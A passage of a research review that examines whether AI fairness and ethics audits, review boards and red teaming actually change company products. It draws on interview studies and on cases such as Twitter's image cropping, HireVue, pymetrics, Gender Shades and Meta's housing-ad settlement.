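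An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic engagement. The product team resisted because the content was too small a part of the platform to affect its main targets. At another company, a team that had worked on explaining AI systems to users moved to legal compliance. One of its members felt that the team was now doing what was right for the business but not for the people who used its products.

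The quality argument can also support the wrong change. Some executives wanted to reduce all political and civic content on their platform because they thought users would find the platform more entertaining with less of it. Staff responsible for the integrity of information had to point out that some of this content was valuable to society.

These accounts fit what external auditors said about their clients. In both cases, the law strongly influenced which problems got attention. A weak or narrow law might therefore limit in-house ethics work as well as formal audits, because staff would lack their best argument for addressing problems the law doesn't cover.

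### Who has authority and who takes the risk

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. They found that product managers held most of the power because they controlled the time, people and money needed for any fix. Coworkers were mostly friendly towards ethics staff and said they wanted to help, but resisted recommendations that threatened the launch date.

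Timing made this worse, because teams often came to interviewees after training the model, when serious changes would have to be rushed at the last minute. Interviewees had good experiences when a team consulted them while it was still designing the product. In some cases the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all, and this is harder to recommend once the team has built it.

Companies also judged their product teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw any evidence that strong. The company would leave the product unchanged unless somebody could prove that pursuing engagement was unprofitable.

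Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three different bosses in three months.

Ali and colleagues also describe the personal risk of raising a concern. One man started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to tell teams to stop a launch, without protection or enough seniority. Interviewees said that such pressure was greater for people from marginalised groups. If employees fear for their jobs, some problems will never reach anyone with the authority to act on them, even if the audit is good.

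Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) had heard similar complaints when they interviewed practitioners for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* about which company structures helped or hindered responsible AI and which processes they hoped to have in future. According to Ahlawat and colleagues' summary of that study, the main obstacles were decision-making structures that held nobody accountable and projects chosen haphazardly in response to events. By 2023 some companies had introduced regular release reviews and shared tools, but their ethics staff still lacked authority over products.

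### Committees that can refuse a system

An algorithm review board is an internal committee that reviews proposed AI systems. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) give the most detailed account of these boards in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. Eight worked in organisations that had such a board, though the name varied, and five of the eight boards could decide whether a system went ahead.

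| Board's sector | What the board reviews | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Systems selected by risk | No power to decide |
| Technology | Documentation | No power to decide |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | The co-chairs decide |
| Health | Systems in development, on request | No power to decide |
| Finance | Everything, in more depth where risk is higher | Consensus |
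| Finance | Everything, in more depth where risk is higher | Consensus |

Both finance boards and three of the four health boards could refuse a system, while the technology and government boards could only advise. Eight boards are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense because financial firms already employ staff to check the risks of their models, and an AI review can use the same procedures. Ten of the 17 interviewees said fitting AI governance into an organisation's existing governance was important to its success, more than named any other factor.

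The boards worked at very different speeds. At one financial firm, approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model and take two weeks to a month for a complex one. A health organisation could take over a year to approve a system that used electronic health records, with several checkpoints. Some boards reviewed a system repeatedly and could affect it without rejecting it, by asking for improvements or approving it with conditions.

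Hadley and colleagues do not report how many systems any board refused, so a board that never used its power to refuse would look the same in their table as one that refused half the systems it reviewed. Nearly all interviewees struggled to say how they would judge a board's success. Some organisations counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, and one counted problems caught before deployment. An interviewee in finance suggested the absence of public failures, which could equally be due to good luck.

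They nonetheless conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance. This is a reasonable reading of interviewees' preferences, and a committee that can say no has an obvious advantage over a policy document. But the conclusion rests on impressions, and 13 of the 17 interviewees also reported tension between responsible AI and profit.

External audits were much rarer than boards. Only the two interviewees from financial companies reported using them. Others said that nobody had defined what makes a good audit, that audits were expensive, or that their companies saw no need for one. One interviewee warned that the paperwork is useless if a company withholds it under legal privilege, the rule that keeps lawyers' confidential advice out of court.

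### How American health systems decide

A hospital is usually deciding whether to use an AI system on its own patients, not whether to sell one. For *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023) interviewed 89 people about how American health systems make this choice. They identified eight decision points, from choosing a problem to solve to updating or retiring the system.

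The fifth decision is the closest to a release gate. Staff evaluate the system's safety, effectiveness and fairness where they intend to use it, then either integrate it into patient care or abandon it. Many organisations saw a need for a "silent trial" first, in which the system makes predictions about current patients but clinicians don't act on them. The hospital can then find out whether the system works badly for some group of patients before it hurts anyone.

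Interviewees said that organisations often abandoned a system because it was no longer valuable, was too expensive, didn't work with their other software, was impossible to implement or failed in a pilot. They did not list bias as a separate reason, although hospitals did test for it. A pilot might fail because the system treated some patients unfairly, but the study doesn't report how often that happened. If a system performed unequally, interviewees recommended adjusting its thresholds, which would change the system without stopping its use.

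One of the problems interviewees raised most often was that hospitals had no standard way to make the final decision. Business administrators who didn't know enough about patient care typically evaluated the products. Vendors often lacked the documents a hospital needed to check a product, or wouldn't share them. Sometimes a clinical leader who knew a vendor began a purchase without a thorough central review, and some organisations set up committees to prevent this.

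Buyers may act on bad findings more readily than sellers, because a hospital loses less by turning down a product than the company that built it would lose by cancelling it. Kim and colleagues didn't test this. Their sample probably also gives a favourable picture of health systems, since 70 of the 89 interviewees worked at organisations that had joined a partnership to improve how health care adopts AI.

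### Red teaming in China

Red teamers try to make an AI system fail or produce harmful content, much as auditors do in the testing stage of an audit. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed this work. The interviewees included company employees, outside contractors and university researchers, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

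Red teams often tested finished products shortly before release, so their results came too late to influence the design. American ethics staff described the same problem. The tests could also be very narrow. At one large social media company, a team of four monitored an AI system that wrote comments under users' posts. Each member had a list of keywords to watch, and the team's discussions stayed within those lists, so the team was unlikely to find harms that nobody had already thought of.

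In one case, leaders ordered a contractor's red team to stop its attacks after the team made a system generate false reports of weather disasters, with some entertaining details added. The leaders had at first thought that such material might attract people to the product, but later they were furious. The contractor explained that "they want the blue team to win", meaning the people who defend the system. This is a single account, but it describes a different failure from the one in the American interviews, where the applied scientist's team could look for problems as long as the launch went ahead.

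Some participants both attacked the system and recommended repairs, which may help a finding reach the right engineer but also makes the tester less independent. Ren and colleagues attribute the weaknesses they found to organisational resistance, inertia and mediocrity. The study had only 17 participants, several of whom had no commercial product to test, so it can't show how common any of this is in Chinese companies.

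### More procedures but low priority

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people working in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these studies, 106 used interviews.

Deng and colleagues found that responsible-AI work has become more formal, especially in studies published since 2023. Earlier studies often described a single enthusiast who ran a fairness test after a public scandal, or a developer who discovered a bias by chance. Newer studies describe dedicated staff, regular fairness tests, mandatory checklists and internal audits. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

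Part of this trend could come from researchers interviewing different people. A study by Vaast, included in the review, is more convincing because it covered the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give ethics work low priority compared with other AI development. Ethics teams have too few people, too little time and budgets that depend on product teams. Some practitioners fear that these conditions are turning their reviews into box-ticking.

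The complaint of low priority isn't confined to the early years. Only 54 of the papers appeared before 2023, so even if all of them reported it, at least 67 of the 107 papers published since then must have reported it too. Companies seem to have added procedures faster than they have added the staff and time to carry them out. This pattern is consistent with decoupling, but also with an honest effort that is still underfunded.

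These counts need careful interpretation because each paper counts once, whether one participant complained or all of them did, and because researchers who ask about obstacles will hear about them. The review also covers some of the interview studies described above, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Its participants were mostly Western, with 130 of the studies including people from the United States and only nine including people from Asia.

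### Who agreed to talk, and when

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. Ethics staff might exaggerate their influence, or blame a product manager for ignoring advice that wasn't very good. Managers also have reasons to be selective. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director who had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely came up in that part of the company, even though academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

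Few of the studies include the person who made the final decision. A product manager may have had a good reason to reject a recommendation, in which case the company would look worse than it is, or may have planned the change before the ethics team suggested it, in which case the audit would look more effective than it was.

Many people also declined to take part. Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 of the 100 people they approached, Hadley and colleagues 17 of 35, and Ali and colleagues 25 of more than 150. Some of those who turned down Ali and colleagues mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. It is hard to know which way this biases the results, because a company might be just as secretive about an audit that made it cancel a product as about one it ignored. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had been laid off, which could have made them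 more candid, more bitter or both.

The interviews are also getting old. Schiff's team finished its interviews before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the American studies of in-house staff and review boards stop in 2023. Since then, the EU has passed its AI Act, which should strengthen arguments based on regulation, while competition to release generative AI has given product teams more reason to hurry. Deng and colleagues note that most of the research still concerns older predictive systems and call for studies inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

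More interviews of the same kind would not reveal how often a finding changes a decision. Only two of the 161 studies in the review used controlled experiments. Companies could produce better evidence from records they already keep. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest tracking how often a company approves a product update even though it exceeds the limit on a bias metric. Suppose 30 updates exceeded the limit in a year and the company approved 24 of them unchanged. The test could then have led the company to stop or alter at most the other six, and a researcher could ask what happened to each one.

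## Case studies of single audits

Interview studies collect opinions about many audits but seldom follow one product from an auditor's finding to a manager's decision. Four well-documented cases from 2020 and 2021 come closer to doing this: a governance audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, a study of photo cropping by Twitter's own researchers, and audits of two hiring tools, HireVue and pymetrics. For each, it helps to know who commissioned the audit, what the auditors could see, what they found and what the company decided. It is hardest to establish whether the company would have made the same decision without the audit.

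### AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca employs more than 76,000 people and uses AI to search for new drugs, read medical images and sort reports of side effects. Its board published a set of AI ethics principles in November 2020. A year later, the company's internal audit department brought in an outside firm to check how far staff had adopted them. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes the audit. The researchers followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. A confidentiality agreement kept them from naming the outside firm.

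The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of people's time. The auditors reviewed company-wide procedures, then looked more closely at particular projects by questioning managers and developers and reading their documents. They did not test individual AI systems or review any code or data. One employee, surprised that the discussion was all about assumptions and paperwork, said "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

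Choosing the projects was difficult. AstraZeneca had decided to give staff examples of systems that its principles covered rather than define AI precisely. One manager still insisted that the team did only large-scale analytics, not AI. The examples were practical, but they left the company without a full inventory of its AI, so the auditors relied on business units to pick the projects. Systems involving outside partners were even harder to examine. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee replied that the partner had it and that attempts to get it had failed.

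In their study of an ethics audit at AstraZeneca, Mökander and Floridi report no system that the company cancelled, delayed or altered, and they don't say what the auditors concluded about any project. They chose not to measure the audit's effect on AI systems because a particular system's ethical risks are hard to assess. The changes they saw came before the auditors arrived, when managers started talking to their teams about the principles and business areas set up procedures so they would have something to show the auditors. Some staff worried that preparing for the audit was distracting from its purpose.

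Some evidence also suggests that audits work by making people deliberate. According to Mökander and Floridi, the most fruitful moments came when staff and auditors discussed how to measure properties such as fairness. One employee said that working with the company's AI ethics team had raised new points to consider when developing a system. But the employee was crediting colleagues, not the auditors, and did not mention any design change.

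*Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) covers a longer period, with observations running until the third quarter of 2022. Three of its five authors worked at AstraZeneca. The paper reports that the audit gave the company "valuable feedback" on its governance but names no product that changed because of it. Any such change would have been hard to attribute to the audit, because AstraZeneca had also created an internal advisory service and a board to review high-risk uses of AI, and about four full-time staff were coordinating the whole effort.

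AstraZeneca fully funded the doctorate for which Mökander did this research, and the researchers got their access through the same relationship. They disclosed the funding and acknowledged that researchers in this position may feel pressure to produce the results the company wants. The published study contains a fair amount that is unflattering, including the finding that parts of the company had still not heard of the compliance document at the time of the audit. But the audit report is not public, so readers have only the researchers' account.

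### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter used to crop large photos automatically to fit users' timelines. A model trained on records of where people look scored each part of a photo for "saliency", or how likely it was to attract attention, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the crop kept a light-skinned person and cut out a dark-skinned one. Others complained that the software focused on women's bodies.

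*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) is a first-party audit by three Twitter employees with full access to the model. They placed photos of two celebrities side by side and recorded which person the model's highest-scoring point fell on. They repeated this 10,000 times for every pairing of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

The model favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people. It chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time, give or take one percentage point. The Black man therefore won 36.5% of the time, so the equivalent of a hiring tool's impact ratio is:

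0.365 ÷ 0.635 = 0.57

The racial gap depended partly on how the researchers ran the test. When the model scored each photo separately, it favored Black men over white men instead of the reverse, but it still favored women. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, so lighter skin may have stood out more, though the researchers call this explanation speculative.

The audit found little evidence for the complaint that crops focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 photos of each sex, at most three crops per sample missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt.

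Yee and colleagues recommended removing the model, whereas an auditor concerned only with a fairness threshold might have recommended retraining it until the ratio was close to one. They did so partly because of how the software used the scores. It always chose the highest-scoring point, so if two faces scored almost the same, the same person would be cropped out every time anyone posted that photo. Picking a point at random, with higher-scoring points more likely to be chosen, would spread the exclusions around but make the crops unpredictable for users.

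The researchers' deeper objection was that no ratio measures what a crop means to the people who see it. Leaving out the darker-skinned of two people means something different in a photo of software engineers than in a photo of criminals, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. A woman cropped to her shirt number may look objectified even though the model chose that area only because of the number. The researchers concluded that the person posting a photo should decide how it looks.

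Twitter did remove the model from cropping, but it began that change before the study was under way. In October 2020 it publicly committed to rely less on automatic cropping and give users more choice. The researchers collected their photos in November. Twitter tested a version with little or no cropping on a small group of users in March 2021 and launched it for everyone in May, the month the paper came out. The complaints came first and were probably enough to get some change. The study may have affected how far the change went, since Twitter had promised only to reduce its reliance on the model and ended up dropping it.

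Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the company laid off nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team the following month. Outsiders can still rerun the cropping analysis because the researchers published their code, but they don't have the access the team would have had to the company's later systems.

### HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue sells video interview software. Its algorithms scored job applicants on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork, and some of its models used applicants' facial movements. On January 12, 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed facial analysis from new assessments. In the same press release, it said an outside audit had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". A reader could easily assume that the audit had led to the removal.

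The audit's findings could not have led HireVue to drop facial analysis, because the company stopped using it before the audit began. In November 2019, the privacy group EPIC complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency (EPIC, *In re HireVue*). The next month, HireVue said it was choosing an independent auditor (Ray, *As Algorithms Battle Biases*, 2019). It stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 (Maurer, *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*, 2021). The consultancy ORCAA carried out the audit in April and May. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) lists the removal as a step that "began before audit", with older models losing the feature as they came up for annual review.

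Accounts differ on why HireVue dropped facial analysis. HireVue said that language analysis had improved to the point where facial analysis no longer added much. EPIC (2021) linked the decision to its complaint and noted that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. ORCAA recorded worries that the feature made applicants uncomfortable and that the software would flag people with head or face coverings for human review more often. These explanations are compatible, since a company has little reason to defend a feature that adds little and attracts complaints. HireVue might also have wanted to drop the feature before an auditor arrived, but there is no direct evidence of this.

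HireVue's removal of facial analysis was also a smaller change than the headlines suggested. Only about 20% of customers used its predictive scoring, its chief executive said, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that the software still analysed applicants' intonation and behaviour.

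The audit did lead to a change that got far less attention. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech for the algorithm. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed by ethnic group, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap.

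This is the clearest link between an audit and a product change in any of the four cases. It is less clear whether the change helped applicants. A person might have judged a short answer more leniently, and ORCAA doesn't report what scores the algorithm gave instead. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own statement that it had made the fixes. Of the 20 steps whose status ORCAA lists, HireVue had taken or begun six before the audit and has completed four since. The other ten were in progress or planned.

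Critics objected mostly to how HireVue presented the audit. Its press release called the audited product "a representative use case", whereas ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA had examined only ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, not the ones HireVue builds for particular clients. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that many people accused HireVue of using the audit as a publicity stunt. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of an AI monitoring company, said that turning ORCAA's analysis into marketing undermined the whole field.

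HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use, that the press release had made this clear, and that the audited product overlapped substantially with the assessments most applicants take. Zuloaga also said that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. ORCAA did not examine the code or training data because it chose to focus on how the software affected people.

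### pymetrics

pymetrics screened job applicants with 12 short computer games. An employer's best performers in a role, usually 50 to 100 people, played the games first, and pymetrics trained a model to recognise applicants who played in a similar way. The company promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule before any employer used it. Applicants typically needed a score above the 50th percentile to be "recommended" and above the 70th to be "highly recommended", so the impact ratio had to reach 0.80 at both cut-offs.

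In the summer of 2020, four researchers from Northeastern University checked whether pymetrics kept this promise. They describe the work in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) as a "cooperative audit", in which a company opens its systems to outsiders but doesn't learn in advance what tests they will run. The team read the source code and the records of seven completed client projects. pymetrics had picked five at random from the previous six months. The sixth was included because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test, and the seventh came with its data.

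The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. The auditors then fed in manipulated data, as a dishonest employer might, but could not produce a biased model that the system failed to flag. They also found a weakness in the software, which would have let a pymetrics data scientist skip the fairness test and upload a model anyway. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

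The auditors stated that pymetrics had "passed the audit", subject to the limits they had set out, and they report no change to the product. The company could have made one quietly, because the contract gave it 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it in public. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), which re-examines the case, notes that the system continued in operation. pymetrics already had more than 600 active client projects in the year of the audit and would presumably have carried on without one. If the audit influenced a decision, it was probably employers' decision to buy the tool, since the contract called for a report that pymetrics could give to its clients.

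The auditors worried that working for free would exploit graduate students and set a precedent that few other auditors could afford to follow, so they accepted a grant to the university. Because pymetrics paid the grant in full before it saw the findings, it couldn't withhold payment after a bad result. But it had still chosen its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has published the contract, the budget and an agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors.

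Much of the dispute over the audit's independence concerned the label "third-party" and the fact that four of the conference paper's eight authors, including pymetrics' co-founder, worked for the company. The audit report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), is a separate document with only Northeastern authors, though the public version omits a section at pymetrics' request. According to the conference paper, company staff did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

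That answers the criticism that pymetrics decided the findings itself, but a team under contract to the company is still a second-party auditor. Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditing organisation ForHumanity, argued that, without agreed standards, reports like those on pymetrics and HireVue aren't audits at all, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

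Auditors can sometimes get funding from outside the organisation they audit. An EU research programme funded *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency done with the agency's cooperation.

### When the company chooses what to show

A company can influence an audit without touching the results, by choosing what the auditors look at. Suppose a company has 40 AI projects, four of them with serious problems, and the auditors have time for five. If they draw the five at random, the chance of including at least one of the bad projects is:

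1 − (36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36) ≈ 0.43

If managers choose the five projects to be audited and avoid the troubled ones, there is no chance that the audit will include a troubled project. Managers need not be hiding anything to produce this result. When asked for a good example, a manager will naturally suggest a project with complete documents and a helpful team, which is likely to be one of the better-run projects. The auditors at AstraZeneca couldn't have insisted on choosing projects at random, because there was no complete list of AI systems. Without such a list, nobody can tell how typical the audited projects are.

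ORCAA wanted to find difficult problems, so it encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" use. This approach is sensible as long as nobody presents the result as typical. Random selection suits an auditor who wants to know how a company usually behaves.

The company can also limit what an audit examines. pymetrics and its auditors agreed beforehand that the audit would not dispute the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. According to the paper, pymetrics was interested in combined groups but feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators don't recognise. The auditors also left open whether the games predict how well someone will do a job. A selection method can satisfy the four-fifths rule without predicting this. A coin toss would, because it passes every group at about the same rate. pymetrics did require its models to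 reach a minimum level of predictive performance, but an applicant rejected over a game might reasonably care more about whether the games predict job performance than about the questions the audit answered.

Twitter's researchers had more freedom to question the product's purpose. Users' public complaints had already set the topic, and the researchers eventually asked whether software should crop people out of photos at all. None of the other three audits addressed a question that basic.

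### The four cases compared

| | AstraZeneca | Twitter | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The company, from an outside firm | The company, from its own researchers | The company, from a consultancy | The company, through a grant to a university |
| What the auditors could see | Procedures, staff and documents for projects that business units chose | The model itself | Documents, staff and outside groups, for one use of the product | Source code, sample projects and one full set of data |
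| Main finding | Not public | Differences by race and sex, and a flawed purpose | No failure of the legal standard, but several concerns | The code applied the four-fifths rule as promised |
| What the company did | Built up its governance, partly in preparation | Removed the model from cropping | Changed how it scored short answers | Kept the product in use |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Some of it, as a wider programme was under way | Some change, yes; full removal is uncertain | Probably not, as the audit prompted the analysis | Almost certainly |

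Cases like these help researchers work out how an audit can change a product. At HireVue, the audit led someone to compare a rate that the company had apparently not compared before, and an inexpensive fix followed. AstraZeneca's staff reacted to the audit before it began, and Twitter's researchers used a complaint about bias to argue for giving users control. Each of these mechanisms could operate elsewhere, so researchers can look for them in other audits.

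The table doesn't show how often audits change products. Two of the four companies changed a product, but these cases are known because the companies agreed to publicity, and most companies don't. The Markup reports that nondisclosure agreements cover almost all audit reports. Many audits never start. Cathy O'Neil, the founder of ORCAA, said the most common reason she loses a job is that a company's lawyers fear she will find a problem they can't fix, because the company could then no longer claim ignorance. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of audits drawn up before anyone knew the results, including audits that companies would prefer to keep private.

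## Public audits followed by a second measurement

ORCAA's only evidence that HireVue had changed how it scored short answers was HireVue's own statement. An auditor can avoid this problem by running the same test on the product again later. If the result changes by more than chance would explain, the product has changed. To show that the audit caused the change, the auditor also has to compare the product with similar products that nobody audited. Researchers have seldom done either. The best-known attempt concerns software that labels a face in a photo as male or female.

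### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three facial-analysis products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) sold to software developers. It was a third-party audit, and the researchers had only the same access as any paying developer.

Light-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard set of test images and 86% of another, so a product could score well on either while failing on darker faces. The researchers therefore collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type.

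In May 2017 the products labelled between 88% and 94% of all the photos correctly, but they mislabelled between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Photo quality didn't explain the gap. On the South African photos, which were consistent in quality and included people of many skin types, Microsoft's product mislabelled only darker-skinned women.

The researchers released the results in stages, much as security researchers do when they find a flaw in software. On December 19, 2017, they sent the companies a version of the paper that didn't name any of them. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies in February 2018, the same month the researchers presented the paper at a conference.

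### The second round

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photos through the three products again in August 2018. They also tested two products that the first audit had not covered, one from Amazon and one from a smaller company, Kairos.

| Product | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
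|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not measured | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not measured | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three audited companies had released new versions. Among the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the photos, Microsoft's errors fell from about 56 to about four, a drop that chance can't explain. The companies' overall error rates also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they had not improved results for one group by making them worse for everyone else.

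IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which gives some reason to credit the audit. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice in December, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

IBM also tested its own update and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0% on the original test. The error rate had therefore only halved on that test, rather than falling to a tenth of its original level as IBM's figure suggested.

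The researchers had not shared their photos with any company, but their first paper described the set well enough for someone to rebuild it. A company could therefore have tuned its product to those faces, in which case the improvement might be smaller on photos of other people.

### The missing baseline

Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group because nobody had measured their products in 2017. Their error rates were much higher than Microsoft's in August 2018, but nobody knows whether the products had been improving.

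The usual way to use a comparison group is a difference-in-differences estimate. It takes the change in the audited product and subtracts the change in the unaudited one, on the assumption that both would have changed equally without the audit. For Microsoft and Amazon, with x as Amazon's unknown error rate in 2017, the estimate is:

(1.5 − 20.8) − (31.4 − x) = x − 50.7

If Amazon's error rate was already 31.4% in 2017, the audit's estimated effect on Microsoft would be the whole 19.3-point improvement. If it was 50.7%, Amazon would have improved just as much without being named, and the estimated effect would be zero. An error rate that high is worse than tossing a coin, so it's hard to believe that Amazon improved as much as Microsoft. The same calculation for Kairos gives zero at a starting rate of 41.8%, which isn't so far above IBM's starting rate of 34.7%. The 2017 rates for Amazon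 and Kairos are missing, so these calculations only show how much the estimate depends on them.

Kairos and Amazon were also an imperfect comparison group. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit, so that audit may already have influenced its product. They chose Amazon after learning that it was promoting its software to the police. Companies chosen for these reasons may differ from Microsoft and IBM in other ways.

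Even so, the audit probably sped up the updates by the three companies that researchers publicly named, though by how much is unknown. All three reduced their errors within months, and two of them mentioned the audit when they did so. In August 2018, two other companies were selling products with errors about as large as those found in 2017, so general progress in the industry had not removed the problem.

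The improvement was also narrow, and evidently did not extend to checking whether two photos show the same person. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on that task, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. IBM also created a new ethical problem when it sought more varied training photos, because it built a dataset from Flickr pictures of people who had not agreed to be in it.

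### Accuracy and the 2020 withdrawals

In June 2020 IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. The case for crediting *Gender Shades* with these decisions as well is much weaker, although people sometimes do so.

The announcements came more than two years after the audit, during mass protests over racial injustice and policing in the United States. Civil rights groups had been campaigning against police use of facial recognition, and some cities had banned it. The audit contributed to that pressure. Shareholders cited it in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. But it was one influence among several, and a second measurement cannot separate its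 effect from the others.

The decisions also addressed a concern other than accuracy. Microsoft had almost closed the accuracy gap on this test by 2018, but it still refused to sell the software to the police in 2020. Some critics feared police surveillance with accurate software at least as much as mistakes by inaccurate software, so a lower error rate would not have satisfied them.

### Facebook's ad delivery

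An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad. Facebook's algorithm then decides which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will find it relevant. In 2019, researchers who bought their own ads found that Facebook delivered job and housing ads to audiences skewed by sex and race, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared ads for jobs that needed similar qualifications and again found a skew by sex.

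Two years of publicity had not eliminated the skew. The two studies used different ads and methods, so they can't show whether it shrank in between.

The company rebuilt the system only after the government sued. After the federal housing department investigated, the Justice Department filed a complaint in June 2022 against Meta, Facebook's parent company. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the penalty was $115,054, the most that the Fair Housing Act allowed but a trivial sum for Meta. Far more importantly, Meta had to stop using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's chosen audience, and it had to build what it called the Variance Reduction System for housing ads.

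Variance here means the difference in demographic makeup between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who see it. If half of the eligible audience are women but women account for 42% of the times the ad appears, the variance by sex is 8%. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, published in January 2023, describes targets that rose in stages. By the end of that year, the targets for most housing ads required Meta to keep variance by sex at or below 10% in 91.7% of those ads, and variance by estimated race or ethnicity at or below 10% in 81.0% of them.

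The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results. Meta proposed the firm and the Justice Department agreed to it, so Meta had less control over the choice of auditor than HireVue or pymetrics did, but more than the polluting plants did under the Gujarat reform. The table combines Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports from 2023 and 2024. It shows the share of ads within each limit, among ads that appeared at least 300 times.

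| Variance limit | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race or ethnicity, 10% or less | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race or ethnicity, 5% or less | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and Guidehouse verified its compliance for the three periods in between. Ad delivery clearly became more even during the court's oversight. The reports have no figures from before the new system, though, so they can't show how much the settlement achieved in total. In the last period, about one housing ad in six still had a variance above 10% for race or ethnicity.

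Guidehouse recalculated the results and matched Meta's figures exactly, but its check was only partly independent. It worked from totals that Meta supplied because data on individual users were not available. Meta doesn't record users' race, so it estimated race from surnames and postal areas. It also added random noise to protect privacy. When Guidehouse tested the method on invented data, the noise reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%, which suggests that the noise made Meta's results look worse than they were.

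### Meeting the target without helping anyone

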